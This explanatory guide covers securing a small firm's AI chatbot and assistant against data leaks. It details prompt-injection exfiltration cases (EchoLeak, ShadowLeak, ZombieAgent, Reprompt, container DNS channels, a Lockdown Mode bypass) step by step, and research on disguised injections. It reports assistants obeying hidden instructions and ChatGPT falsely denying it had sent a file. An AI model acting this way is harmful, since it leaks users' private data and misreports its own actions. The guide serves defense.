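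*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, concludes that checking late in the process is far riskier than checking early. In one test it covers, the database returned only the rows that each user could read, and leaks between customers fell from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, which could be chance. The better argument for the method is that a fixed rule gives the same decision every time, although it still depends on correct labels. The survey also cites defenses that remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the labels were wrong, so nobody should be able to read an unlabeled chunk until someone adds a label.

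Customer records need more detailed access checks than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three questions: whether the user may see this person's record, whether the user's role covers this kind of data, and which fields the system must hide. At Tarn, an engineer may be entitled to see Odile Farrant's address but not her payment history. The system has to take the user's identity from the login, never from what someone types in the chat. It also has to check permissions before it asks a clarifying question, because "Do you mean Mrs. Farrant of Mill Lane or Mr. Farrant of Station Road?" reveals where two customers live.

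Labels can't stop every inference. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, warns that a model can work out a restricted fact by combining passages that the user may read. An engineer who can see the visit calendar and a list of homes with key boxes could ask which houses are empty on Tuesday. Tarn can prevent this only by considering which documents are dangerous together.

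### A test plan for Tarn's chatbot

Tarn can test its permissions on a copy of the system with the same model, index and settings as the real one. It plants invented items in this copy, each with a detail that exists nowhere else. Before asking the chatbot anything, it writes down which roles should be able to get each detail from it.

| Planted item | Visitor, not logged in | Customer logged in as Odile Farrant | Engineer assigned to Odile | Office staff |
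|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty sheet with an invented part number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odile's address | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address of a second invented customer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Key-box codes in both customers' records | No | No | No | No |
| Office memo with an invented discount limit | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody should get the codes, because the chatbot doesn't need them. The "Yes" entries need testing as much as the others, since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the rest of the test.

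For each of the 11 "No" entries, a tester writes about ten questions. Some should ask for the detail outright and others indirectly, for example by asking which discounts other customers have received. In others, the tester should pose as a colleague, ask the chatbot to copy out its sources, or combine a permitted request with a forbidden one. At least one should be a conversation in which each question builds on the last answer. Instructions that a third party has hidden in a document need separate tests.

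Tarn also has to decide in advance what counts as a leak. An exact planted detail in the answer counts, and so does a reworded version, such as "up to a fifth off" for a 20 percent limit. A realistic address counts only if it matches a record. To find leaks that involve no planted detail, a tester can ask the model the same question without the knowledge base and look for sentences that appear only in the chatbot's answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison as an attack in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*. They report over 90 percent accuracy in identifying private content when the documents covered one field, and 80 percent when the documents covered several.

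A test should count as failed if a forbidden passage reached the chatbot's context, even if the answer didn't mention it, because the next answer might. Testers can see this only in the system's logs. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends recording the query, the user's identity, the sources and their versions, and the decision to allow, deny or redact, with a reason. Using the logs also reduces the number of runs needed. The same search usually returns the same passages, so running 110 questions once each is a fair test of the access checks.

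The model's answers vary, so a tester needs to ask each question many times. If the tester asks the ten questions for one entry 30 times each and sees no leak in 300 answers, the true leak rate for those questions is probably below 1 percent. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is three divided by the number of tries.) Covering all 11 entries takes 3,300 answers, which a script can collect overnight. The test provides little evidence about questions nobody thought of, and Tarn should repeat it whenever it changes the model, the import software or the permissions.

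Question limits slow down copying, but they don't protect individual records, since one successful question is enough to steal a record. If Tarn has 2,000 passages and the system fetches five at a time, a thief needs at least 400 questions to see them all. With a limit of 30 questions a day, that would take two weeks, or less than two days for a thief with ten accounts. Shorter answers also help, since Qi and colleagues obtained 750 words per query.

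Tarn could also count how many different passages each account has retrieved. A customer with a broken boiler needs only a few, whereas the ordinary-looking questions in *Silent Leaks* could retrieve about 900 in one session. The input and output filters that failed against that attack checked the wording of single questions and answers, so they could not detect the total. The count would miss a thief who spreads the questions over many accounts, and Tarn would have to set the threshold for a suspicious count based on how its own customers use the chatbot.

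## Closing the routes by which hidden instructions send data out

Access checks stop users from taking data they aren't allowed to see, but they don't help when the user is the victim. Suppose Tarn Heating's office manager has an AI assistant that can read her mailbox and the customer files, and she asks it to summarize the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to look up a customer's key-box code and send it to a certain web address. The assistant works with her permissions, and she is allowed to see the code, so the access check doesn't stop the assistant from reading it.

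### Three conditions for a theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, names three conditions that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If Tarn's assistant read nothing written by strangers, they could not give it hidden instructions. If it had no private data, there would be nothing to steal. If it could not communicate externally, the code would stay in a conversation that only the office manager sees. A single email tool can meet all three conditions, because it can read private messages, receive text from anyone and send messages out.

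Removing one of the conditions is more reliable than trying to recognize attacks, because an assistant with no way to send data out can't leak it, however an email is worded. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying. If each email has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, 20 differently worded emails have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker can buy the same assistant and test emails on it.

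Of the three, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. Tarn's assistant would be useless to the office without private data, and it couldn't read email without taking in untrusted content. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had collected by June 2025, usually by closing the route the data took. Closing the route doesn't stop the injection itself, so a hidden instruction can still put false information into a summary.

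### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

In January 2025, Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails and files that its user can read. The attacker needs only an employee's email address, not an account at the victim's company.

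The email read like an ordinary request for its human recipient to gather some project files, and Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions let it through. The email also asked that no reply mention it, so that Copilot would not name it as a source.

The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search then fetched the attacker's email along with the company's documents, putting untrusted text and private files in the same context. Copilot followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive detail it had, and wrote it into the web address of a link in its answer.

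Microsoft had a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link. The link would send the secret only if the employee clicked it, so the researchers replaced it with an image. The chat window loads images as soon as it displays an answer, which would send the secret without a click.

The last obstacle was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load material. The researchers' server was not on Microsoft's list, but a Microsoft Teams preview service was, and it would fetch any address it received. The chat window requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request, including the secret, to the researchers' server.

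The flaw scored a critical 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on June 11. The company reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers could hardly have noticed a theft, since they would have seen a broken image at most. Microsoft could check more easily because the requests passed through one of its services.

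The list of allowed domains came closer to working than any other defense in the chain. It blocked the researchers' server regardless of the email's wording, and failed only because a service on the list forwarded requests. Willison has collected similar failures. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce assistant still included an expired domain, so researchers registered it and received customers' details in their server logs. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a public site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, could contact Anthropic's own servers, and researchers had it upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. Before adding a domain to such a list, Tarn should check whether strangers can receive data through it.

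### Web addresses that the assistant opens

In EchoLeak, the request started from the employee's own program. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a theft that took place entirely on OpenAI's servers. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web for several minutes to write a report and can connect to a user's Gmail account. A crafted email made the agent add an employee's name and home address to a URL and open it. The victim saw nothing, and their company could not have seen the request on its own network.

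Radware's first attempts failed because the agent refused plain requests to send personal data. The researchers then told the agent to encode the data before adding it to the web address, describing the encoding as a security measure. The software that carried out the request received only a string that looked meaningless. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. ChatGPT already restricted the addresses from which it would display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

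OpenAI responded with a rule that ChatGPT may open a web address only exactly as it received it. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware researchers got around this rule within weeks. Their email contained a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent spelled out the stolen data by opening these addresses one at a time, without altering any of them.

The rule failed because the agent's choice of address can itself carry data. Each choice from 37 addresses can carry about 5.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 37), and sending a six-digit key-box code takes six visits. To close this route, a defender has to stop the agent from opening addresses that the attacker supplied. OpenAI's next rule did this for email. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a digest of an Ars Technica story, the agent may no longer open a link from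 an email unless the link is in a well-known public index or the user provided it.

Anthropic had to make a similar correction to Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site that told Claude to find the user's profile by following the site's links letter by letter. The site's logs then contained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links in fetched pages.

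ZombieAgent could also keep stealing data after the first theft. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected app, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and an app afterwards. A file that the victim shared could therefore make ChatGPT save a standing instruction to memory. In every later chat, ChatGPT would then read the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it before answering. Blocking the route by which the data leaves would stop the theft, but Tarn would still have to delete the saved instruction.

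### Links that carry a prompt

A link can both deliver the instructions and carry the data away. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found on companies' websites open an assistant with a request already filled in, and a thief can use the same feature. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described Reprompt, an attack that began with a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site. One click opened the consumer version of Copilot in the victim's logged-in session and submitted the attacker's request. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first request, so repeating the request got the data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month.

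As with the buttons, the request arrives as if the user had typed it, and copied prompts work the same way. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) notes that people routinely paste in prompts from websites that promise better results or free premium features.

### Ways out that nobody had listed

ChatGPT can run code in a container, a sealed environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. Check Point Research found that the container could still look up domain names. When a program looks up a name, a chain of servers forwards the request until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that has been written into the name. The reply can also carry data back, which the researchers used to run commands inside the container.

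In Check Point's demonstration, a user gave laboratory results to a customized ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. No confirmation box appeared, because neither the model nor the software around it treated a domain name lookup as sending data. When the user asked whether the file had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

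A second container flaw let data pass from one ChatGPT account to another. Check Point Research reported it in September 2026, and ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains how it worked. Containers could not contact each other, but they all fetched software packages from one internal server. Their login details also let them attach labels to files on that server, and one account's container could read labels written by another's. Check Point used the labels to pass an instruction to a victim's session and return messages from the victim's Gmail. This required the victim to have already connected Gmail and to load the attacker's instructions, for example by opening a shared conversation.

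The third case bypassed a feature that OpenAI had built to close such routes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that became available to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits browsing to saved copies of pages, turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, and on personal accounts blocks live connections to other apps. It does not stop hidden instructions from reaching the model. Willison welcomed it because it relies on fixed rules that injected instructions can't override.

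However, ChatGPT also displays previews of web pages that it has written, and Lockdown Mode did not cover every action a preview could take. In The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Check Point explains that the preview could not contact outside sites, but a frame nested inside it could open an unrestricted popup window that could send the chat to an attacker. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, users of the older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, only had to chat with a customized ChatGPT that the attacker had made, without clicking anything. When Check Point repeated its test after the fix, the method no longer worked.

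| Flaw | Way out | What the vendor closed | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | Stolen data added to a web address | Adding anything to an address | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Choice among ready-made addresses | Most links that arrive in email | December 16, 2025 |
| Code container (ChatGPT) | Domain-name lookups | The lookup channel | February 20, 2026 |
| Web fetch tool (Claude) | Links followed letter by letter | Links inside fetched pages | By July 2026 |
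| Shared package server (ChatGPT) | Labels on shared files | The server, which OpenAI retired | By September 2026 |
| HTML preview (ChatGPT) | Popup windows | Two permissions of the preview's sandbox | September 18, 2026 |

Fixes could take months. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent 81 days after Radware first reported it on September 26, 2025. In the last three ChatGPT cases, the data left through features unrelated to sending messages. A company that relies on a vendor's assistant can't inspect those features, so it should assume that some way out remains and limit the private data the assistant can reach.

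### The same leak under a harmless label

Closing these routes would matter less if models reliably refused to leak data. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarize a web page. The agent's tools were dummies that only recorded what it tried to do. An attack counted as successful if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean version of the page but leaked it when it read the poisoned version.

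Ten kinds of openly worded attack all failed against OpenAI's gpt-4o. The researchers then disguised the page's request for the secret. When the page described the secret as a checksum needed for the summary, or as a configuration value, gpt-4o leaked it in all 20 attempts. The table gives the average success rate for the ten openly worded attacks and for eight versions of another request, seven of them disguised.

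| Model | Openly worded attacks | Mostly disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Rahman and Kim found a large gap in five of the six models. The sixth, Mistral, already leaked the most under the openly worded attacks. The averages depend heavily on the exact wording. When the researchers rewrote the checksum page five ways, success against gpt-4o ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of those versions would have had a 96 percent chance that at least one worked.

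Inventing a new disguise was much harder. The researchers wrote 13 new pages with other pretexts, and none worked in 130 attempts. But when they put some of the same pretexts into the checksum page, up to 60 percent of attempts succeeded. An attacker who obtains one working page can therefore adapt it with little effort, while one who starts from nothing may fail.

The rule about the secret made little difference. In a separate run, the disguised requests succeeded 31.9 percent of the time with the rule and 38.1 percent without it, a gap small enough to be chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that gpt-4o treated the disguised request as part of the job, without weighing it against the rule. A stricter rule against sending the secret "in any form" cut the rate to zero, but with a rule that listed the forbidden behaviors and left out that phrase, the rate was 48.8 percent.

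These models are old (OpenAI released gpt-4o in 2024), and the four open ones are small. Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid attempts. They can't tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else was responsible, and with so few attempts the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4 percent.

The best evidence on recent models is a test, reported by Willison, that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered versions of coding agents available on July 17, 2026. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decides which actions to allow without asking the user. This is far better than the results for the 2024 models, although it reflects the combined effect of the models and auto mode.

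The 720 attacks came from only 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen. By the rule of three, even with no successes in 72 scenarios, about 4 percent of similar scenarios could still work, and an attacker would look for those. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in the job, and he still prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything harmful.

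### What each defense stops

| Defense | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads incoming text | Instructions that resemble the ones it knows | New wording, as in EchoLeak |
| Rule that the agent may not alter addresses | Data added to a link | A choice among addresses the attacker supplied |
| Network block on all but listed destinations | Any direct request to an unlisted server, whatever the wording or encoding | Listed services that forward data or accept strangers' accounts, and channels the block doesn't cover |
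| User confirmation | Visible, unusual actions, if the user reads the box | Actions the software doesn't treat as sending, and approvals out of habit |

Classifiers can do well on attacks described in their instructions. Rahman and Kim used gpt-4o-mini only to judge whether a page asked for a secret to be disclosed, signed, encoded or sent. It caught all 80 pages in the disguised family and flagged no clean ones, although the same model leaked most of the time when it was the agent. But its instructions described this attack, so Rahman and Kim call the result an upper bound. A classifier is useful as an extra layer and for alerting staff to an attempt, but Tarn shouldn't rely on it to stop the key-box codes leaking.

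Rahman and Kim also tested defenses that don't depend on recognizing the attack. Blocking every unlisted destination cut leaks to zero. This follows from the experiment's design, which defined a leak as sending the secret to an unlisted server or showing it to the user. The block also stops legitimate traffic to unlisted sites. A filter that searched outgoing requests for the secret failed once the agent encoded it. Data-loss-prevention software has the same weakness. When the researchers updated the filter to decode several encodings, secrets in another common encoding still got through every time.

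The other successful defense split the agent in two, so that the part that chose the actions and held the secret never saw the web page, which a separate part read. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, none of 80 disguised attacks succeeded, and 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages were still good. With SecAlign, a published method that trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text, 32.5 percent of attempts leaked the secret. The split design suits summarizing a page because the plan doesn't depend on what the page says. It would work less well for an assistant that must read an email to decide what to do next. The experiment allowed the agent only one action, so it didn't test whether a secret could leak in pieces over several steps.

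User confirmation did badly as a safeguard in a controlled study. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, and about 910 people approved it. Paid testers may be less careful than people with their own files at stake, but someone who has already clicked "OK" fifty times that morning probably isn't reading closely either. According to Anthropic, which sells auto mode, that feature would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It would still have missed 11 percent, which is too many for it to be the only defense.

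### Setting this up at Tarn

Tarn's customer chatbot needs to send booking confirmations, but it can do so without writing the emails or choosing the recipients. Ordinary software can take the email address from the logged-in customer's record and fill a fixed template with the date and the engineer's name. The chatbot then chooses only whether to send the message. It also shouldn't be able to change the address on the record, because an injected instruction could make it do so before sending the confirmation.

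The office manager's assistant is harder to restrict because it has to read strangers' email. Tarn can turn off remote images in its answers and stop it from opening links that arrive in messages. If the office uses ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode does much of this, but it also disables live browsing and Deep Research. In workspaces that an administrator manages, Tarn must also decide which connected apps to allow. Help Net Security reports that reading from trusted apps is less risky than writing to them, particularly when many people can see the result. For example, if an attacker controls a supplier's account, the assistant could leak data by writing a note in a calendar that Tarn shares with that supplier.

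A confirmation box can still help with the few actions that remain risky, such as sending a file to a new address, if it appears rarely and shows the destination and the exact data. Tarn could also run two separate sessions, one that reads the day's email without access to customer files and one that has the files but reads no email. Anything that passes between them should be in a fixed form, such as a customer number and a date, because a free-text summary could carry a hidden instruction across.

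Tarn can reuse the invented customer records from its permission tests and send the assistant emails that ask for a key-box code in various ways. The assistant's answers won't show whether the code got out, just as ChatGPT denied sending the medical file when it had sent it. The tester needs a log of every outgoing connection, including domain-name lookups and images that the chat window loads. Requests from a vendor's own servers won't appear in Tarn's log, so each email should also point to a server that Tarn controls, where the tester can see what arrives. A honeytoken among the assistant's files could also help detect leaks in daily use.

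## Screening prompts and answers with data-loss-prevention tools

No attacker was involved when the bookkeeper at Tarn Heating leaked a spreadsheet of overdue accounts by pasting it into a public chatbot. This is probably the most common way for private data to reach an AI system that shouldn't have it. Netskope (2026), which sells data-loss-prevention (DLP) software, counted its customers' AI alerts between June 2025 and July 2026. Of every 10,000 alerts, 8,752 were for sensitive data that a person or agent had sent to an AI application (Lagonsin, 2026, *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*). Another 924 were for answers containing information that the recipient had no right to see, and 129 were for prompt injection and other attempts to override a model's rules. Alerts are an imperfect guide to how often each problem occurs, since a successful injection may not raise one.

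### What staff send to outside chatbots

In March 2023, Samsung Electronics employees pasted company material, including semiconductor source code, into ChatGPT several times. Samsung then banned all generative AI services, according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026).

In January 2026, Politico reported a similar case at CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency that helped write the 2025 guidance on protecting AI data. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* cites unnamed officials who said that the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". Most staff in CISA's parent department could not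 use ChatGPT, but he had a temporary exception. Automated alerts flagged the uploads, and officials reviewed whether they had done any harm, but the outcome of that review is not public.

CISA called its chief's use of ChatGPT "short-term and limited" and said it ended in mid-July 2025. Lacsina, in *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, dates the alerts to August, so either one date is wrong or the alerts came weeks after the uploads. The alerts evidently did not prevent the uploads. The department also had a safer tool, its own chatbot, which was configured to keep data inside federal systems.

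Estimates of how often this happens come mostly from companies that sell security products. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the broadest data, from almost a hundred contributors. Netskope and Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) measured their own customers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai recently bought.

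| Company | What it sells | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Network and security services | AI use on company devices, October 2024 to November 2025 | 67 percent of AI users used a non-company account |
| Netskope | DLP and cloud security | Breaches of its customers' AI data rules in 2025 | 223 a month at the average organization |
| Cyberhaven | Data security software | AI use at 222 companies in 2025 | 39.7 percent of interactions involved sensitive data |
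| Akamai | Network security and the LayerX browser product | AI conversations at LayerX customers | 47 percent took place through personal accounts |

Netskope's average organization sent 18,000 prompts a month and had 223 breaches, or about 1.2 percent of prompts, while Cyberhaven found sensitive data in 39.7 percent of interactions. Cyberhaven counts anything that a customer's rules mark as sensitive, which may include material that staff are allowed to put into an approved tool. Netskope counts only breaches of a rule, and it found that half of organizations have no enforceable data rules for AI. Neither figure measures how often disclosures caused harm.

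Netskope also reports that breaches doubled in a year while prompts rose sixfold, and infers that many breaches go undetected. That may be right, but breaches per prompt would also have fallen if most of the extra prompts were harmless.

A survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the company CybSafe gives a rough check on these figures. Of the 6,500 people polled in seven countries, 43 percent said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. The figure depends on what each person considered sensitive.

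### How the software recognizes sensitive text

The simplest DLP rule describes the shape of the data, such as 16 digits in groups of four for a payment card. Many other numbers have that shape, so the software also checks the digits against the Luhn formula, which every ordinary card number satisfies. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the total is a multiple of 10, the number passes.

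Payment companies use 5555 5555 5555 4444 as a test number. The digits to double are six fives and two fours. Each five becomes 10 and then 1, and each four becomes 8, which gives 22. The other eight digits add up to 38. The total is 60, so the number passes. If someone mistyped the last digit as 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes the check-digit test, so a list of 1,000 parcel numbers of that length would produce about 100 false matches. Tarn's key-box codes are harder to recognize because they have no check digit, and a six-digit number could also be a date or an invoice number. A rule for them has to look for nearby words such as "key box", so it misses messages that describe the box in other words.

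Exact matching avoids this problem by comparing the text with Tarn's own records. The software stores a hash of each customer's phone number, address and code, then hashes the words and numbers in every prompt and looks for matches. A phone number raises an alert only if it belongs to a customer. Because any change to the text changes its hash, the software has to remove spaces and punctuation before hashing, and it would still miss "14 Mill Ln" if the record had "14 Mill Lane".

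Short values cause false matches here as well. If 5,000 customers have different six-digit codes, one random six-digit number in 200 will match somebody's. Tarn could require a code and a surname in the same prompt before counting a match. The hashes also need protection, because a thief who stole them could hash all million possible codes and see which matched. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

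A document fingerprint is useful for longer text, such as a contract. One common method hashes every run of, for example, five consecutive words and counts how many of the hashes match those from a protected document. A 100-word passage has 96 such runs. Replacing one word in the middle changes only five of them, so the software still recognizes a lightly edited copy, but replacing every fifth word changes all 96 and leaves no matches. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance for the financial industry, also suggests searching outside sources for fingerprints of private data to detect leaks that have already happened.

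A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email. The software needs to read only the label, not the document's text. But the label has to be applied first, and it is usually lost when a person copies text from the file into a chat window.

Finally, a trained classifier learns from examples what a contract or a medical note looks like, so it can recognize private material that has no fixed format or that somebody has reworded. Raz and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that such classifiers raise more false alarms than fixed rules do and often have to read the contents of files. If the classifier runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor sees that text too.

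The table lists the result to expect from each method when someone pastes a service note containing a customer's address and key-box code into a chatbot. These results are predicted from how each method works rather than measured.

| Method | Copied unchanged | Reworded | Translated | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and nearby words | Caught | Caught if the words survive | Missed unless the rule includes that language | Missed |
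| Exact match | Caught | Caught if the address or code is unchanged | Caught if the address or code is unchanged | Missed |
| Fingerprint | Caught if the note is on file | Caught only after light edits | Missed | Missed |
| Label on the original file | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Classifier | Usually caught | Often caught | Depends on its training | Usually missed |

### Evidence on accuracy

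Simple filters missed encoded secrets in tests by Rahman and Kim, paraphrased answers in tests by Wang and colleagues, and reformatted text in tests by Jiang and colleagues. All three studies tested deliberate attacks on filters that the researchers had set up themselves, so they don't show how often a commercial product catches sensitive data that an employee carelessly pastes into a chatbot.

The vendors' 2026 figures don't settle that question either, because they count alerts or uses of sensitive data, not how many alerts were mistaken or how many leaks triggered no alert. Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot rules describes what triggers them but gives no true-positive or false-positive rate.

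Tarn can measure both rates itself. It could invent 100 service notes, submit each in the four forms in the table, and record the share each rule catches. It should then run the rules on about 1,000 ordinary staff prompts that contain nothing private to find the false positive rate.

The test should also include notes split across several messages. Akamai points out that staff now share information in fragments, screenshots and long conversations, where each piece may look harmless. A rule that examines one message at a time can miss a code typed in two halves, and would miss a theft that sends one character at a time. Screenshots should have a separate test because text rules can't read an image unless the software first extracts the words from it. Verizon found that images were the second most common type of data, after source code, that staff submitted to outside AI tools.

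### Where the check runs

A company can apply the same rule at several points between an employee typing a prompt and receiving the model's answer. One is a network proxy, a server through which the company routes its web traffic.

| Place | What the check can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Files and copied text in many programs | Phones and home computers |
| Browser | Prompts, uploads and the account in use | AI programs outside the browser |
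| Network proxy | Traffic from company devices | Traffic it can't decrypt, and personal devices |
| AI provider's interface | Text typed into the company's account | Personal accounts and other providers |
| Retrieval step | Passages on their way to the model | Anything the user types or uploads |
| Model's answer | The finished text | Reworded private data, and data that left through a tool |

A browser check would suit Tarn's bookkeeper, who uses a public chatbot on a work laptop. Cyberhaven's browser extension can detect whether an employee has logged in to ChatGPT with a personal or a company account. But more people are using AI programs that run outside the browser. According to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026), the number of people using the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot grew by 43 percent between January and June 2026. These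 programs run directly on the laptop and can read local files, so only a check on the laptop or the network has a chance of detecting what they send.

A check at the AI provider works wherever the employee is, but only for the accounts the provider knows to screen. Raz and colleagues propose that providers also look for canary files before the text reaches the model.

For Tarn's own chatbot, the checks at the retrieval step and on the answer matter most. Screening the answer is a useful backup if a wrong label lets a passage through retrieval, and exact matching would find a key-box code that the model repeated unchanged. Among Netskope's customers, alerts for answers that reveal too much rose in a year from 12 to 31 per organization per week, according to Lagonsin. Netskope links the rise to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools.

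### Blocking, redacting, warning and logging

When a rule matches, the software can block the message, redact the sensitive part, warn the user, or only log the event. Blocking gives the strongest protection, but every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. A frustrated employee may retype the text on a phone, where Tarn's software can't monitor it.

Companies can also block an entire AI application, which requires no judgment about the text. Netskope found that 90 percent of organizations do this and that the average one actively blocks 10 applications. The most commonly blocked is ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text, which many security teams distrust because users must submit their full text. In a year, the number of AI applications that Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600, while the number the average organization uses rose from 6 to 8. Netskope attributes this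 slow growth in use to blocking, but employees may also have settled on a few popular applications for their own reasons, and Netskope's figures don't separate the two explanations.

Blocking works better if staff have an approved chatbot to use instead. In the July 2026 data, 30 percent of AI users still used only personal applications, and a long decline in personal use had stopped around March.

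Redaction would suit the bookkeeper well, because the software replaces each name and address with a placeholder and the chatbot can still draft the reminder letters. But anything the detector misses is still sent to the chatbot, and the user may be less careful about what they paste because the software seems to be protecting it.

A warning leaves the decision to the employee, who may click through it, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with a dangerous command. The warning is more useful if it also links to the approved chatbot, so the employee has another way to finish the job.

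Logging alone is the best way to start, although it doesn't stop anything. A few weeks of logs show which rules constantly raise false alarms, and Tarn can correct those rules before it starts blocking. The logs may contain the sensitive text, so few people should be able to read them. Microsoft, for instance, has a role that lets an administrator edit DLP rules for Copilot but not read anyone's prompts.

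### Setting up Microsoft Purview for Copilot

Purview is Microsoft's set of data-protection tools. If Tarn's office staff use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator can write a Purview policy for it. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the administrator creates a custom policy, chooses Copilot as its location, and adds rules. Choosing Copilot turns off every other location in that policy, so email and laptops need separate policies. These rules don't affect what staff type into ChatGPT.

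Tarn could use three rules.

| What Tarn wants to protect | What triggers the rule | What Copilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Key-box codes | Six digits near the words "key box" in a typed prompt | Gives no answer and searches neither company files nor the web |
| Customer phone numbers | Phone numbers in a typed prompt | Answers from company files without searching the web |
| Confidential files and emails | The "Confidential" label | Leaves the contents out of its answer, but may still cite the item |

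A Purview rule can't combine a label with a type of sensitive text, but one policy can contain both kinds of rule. For sensitive text, the administrator sets a confidence level, which reflects how much evidence supports a match, and an instance count, which is the number of matches needed to trigger the rule. Tarn would set the count to one for codes. It might choose ten for phone numbers, since one number in a prompt is ordinary work but ten may be a customer list.

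Collab365's *Microsoft blocks sensitive data from Copilot prompts with new tool* reports that the rule for blocking prompts is generally available and the rule for web searches is still in preview. Microsoft also supplies a default policy that looks for sensitive text in prompts. The policy starts in simulation mode, which Microsoft says only logs each event, so Tarn can see what the rules would have blocked.

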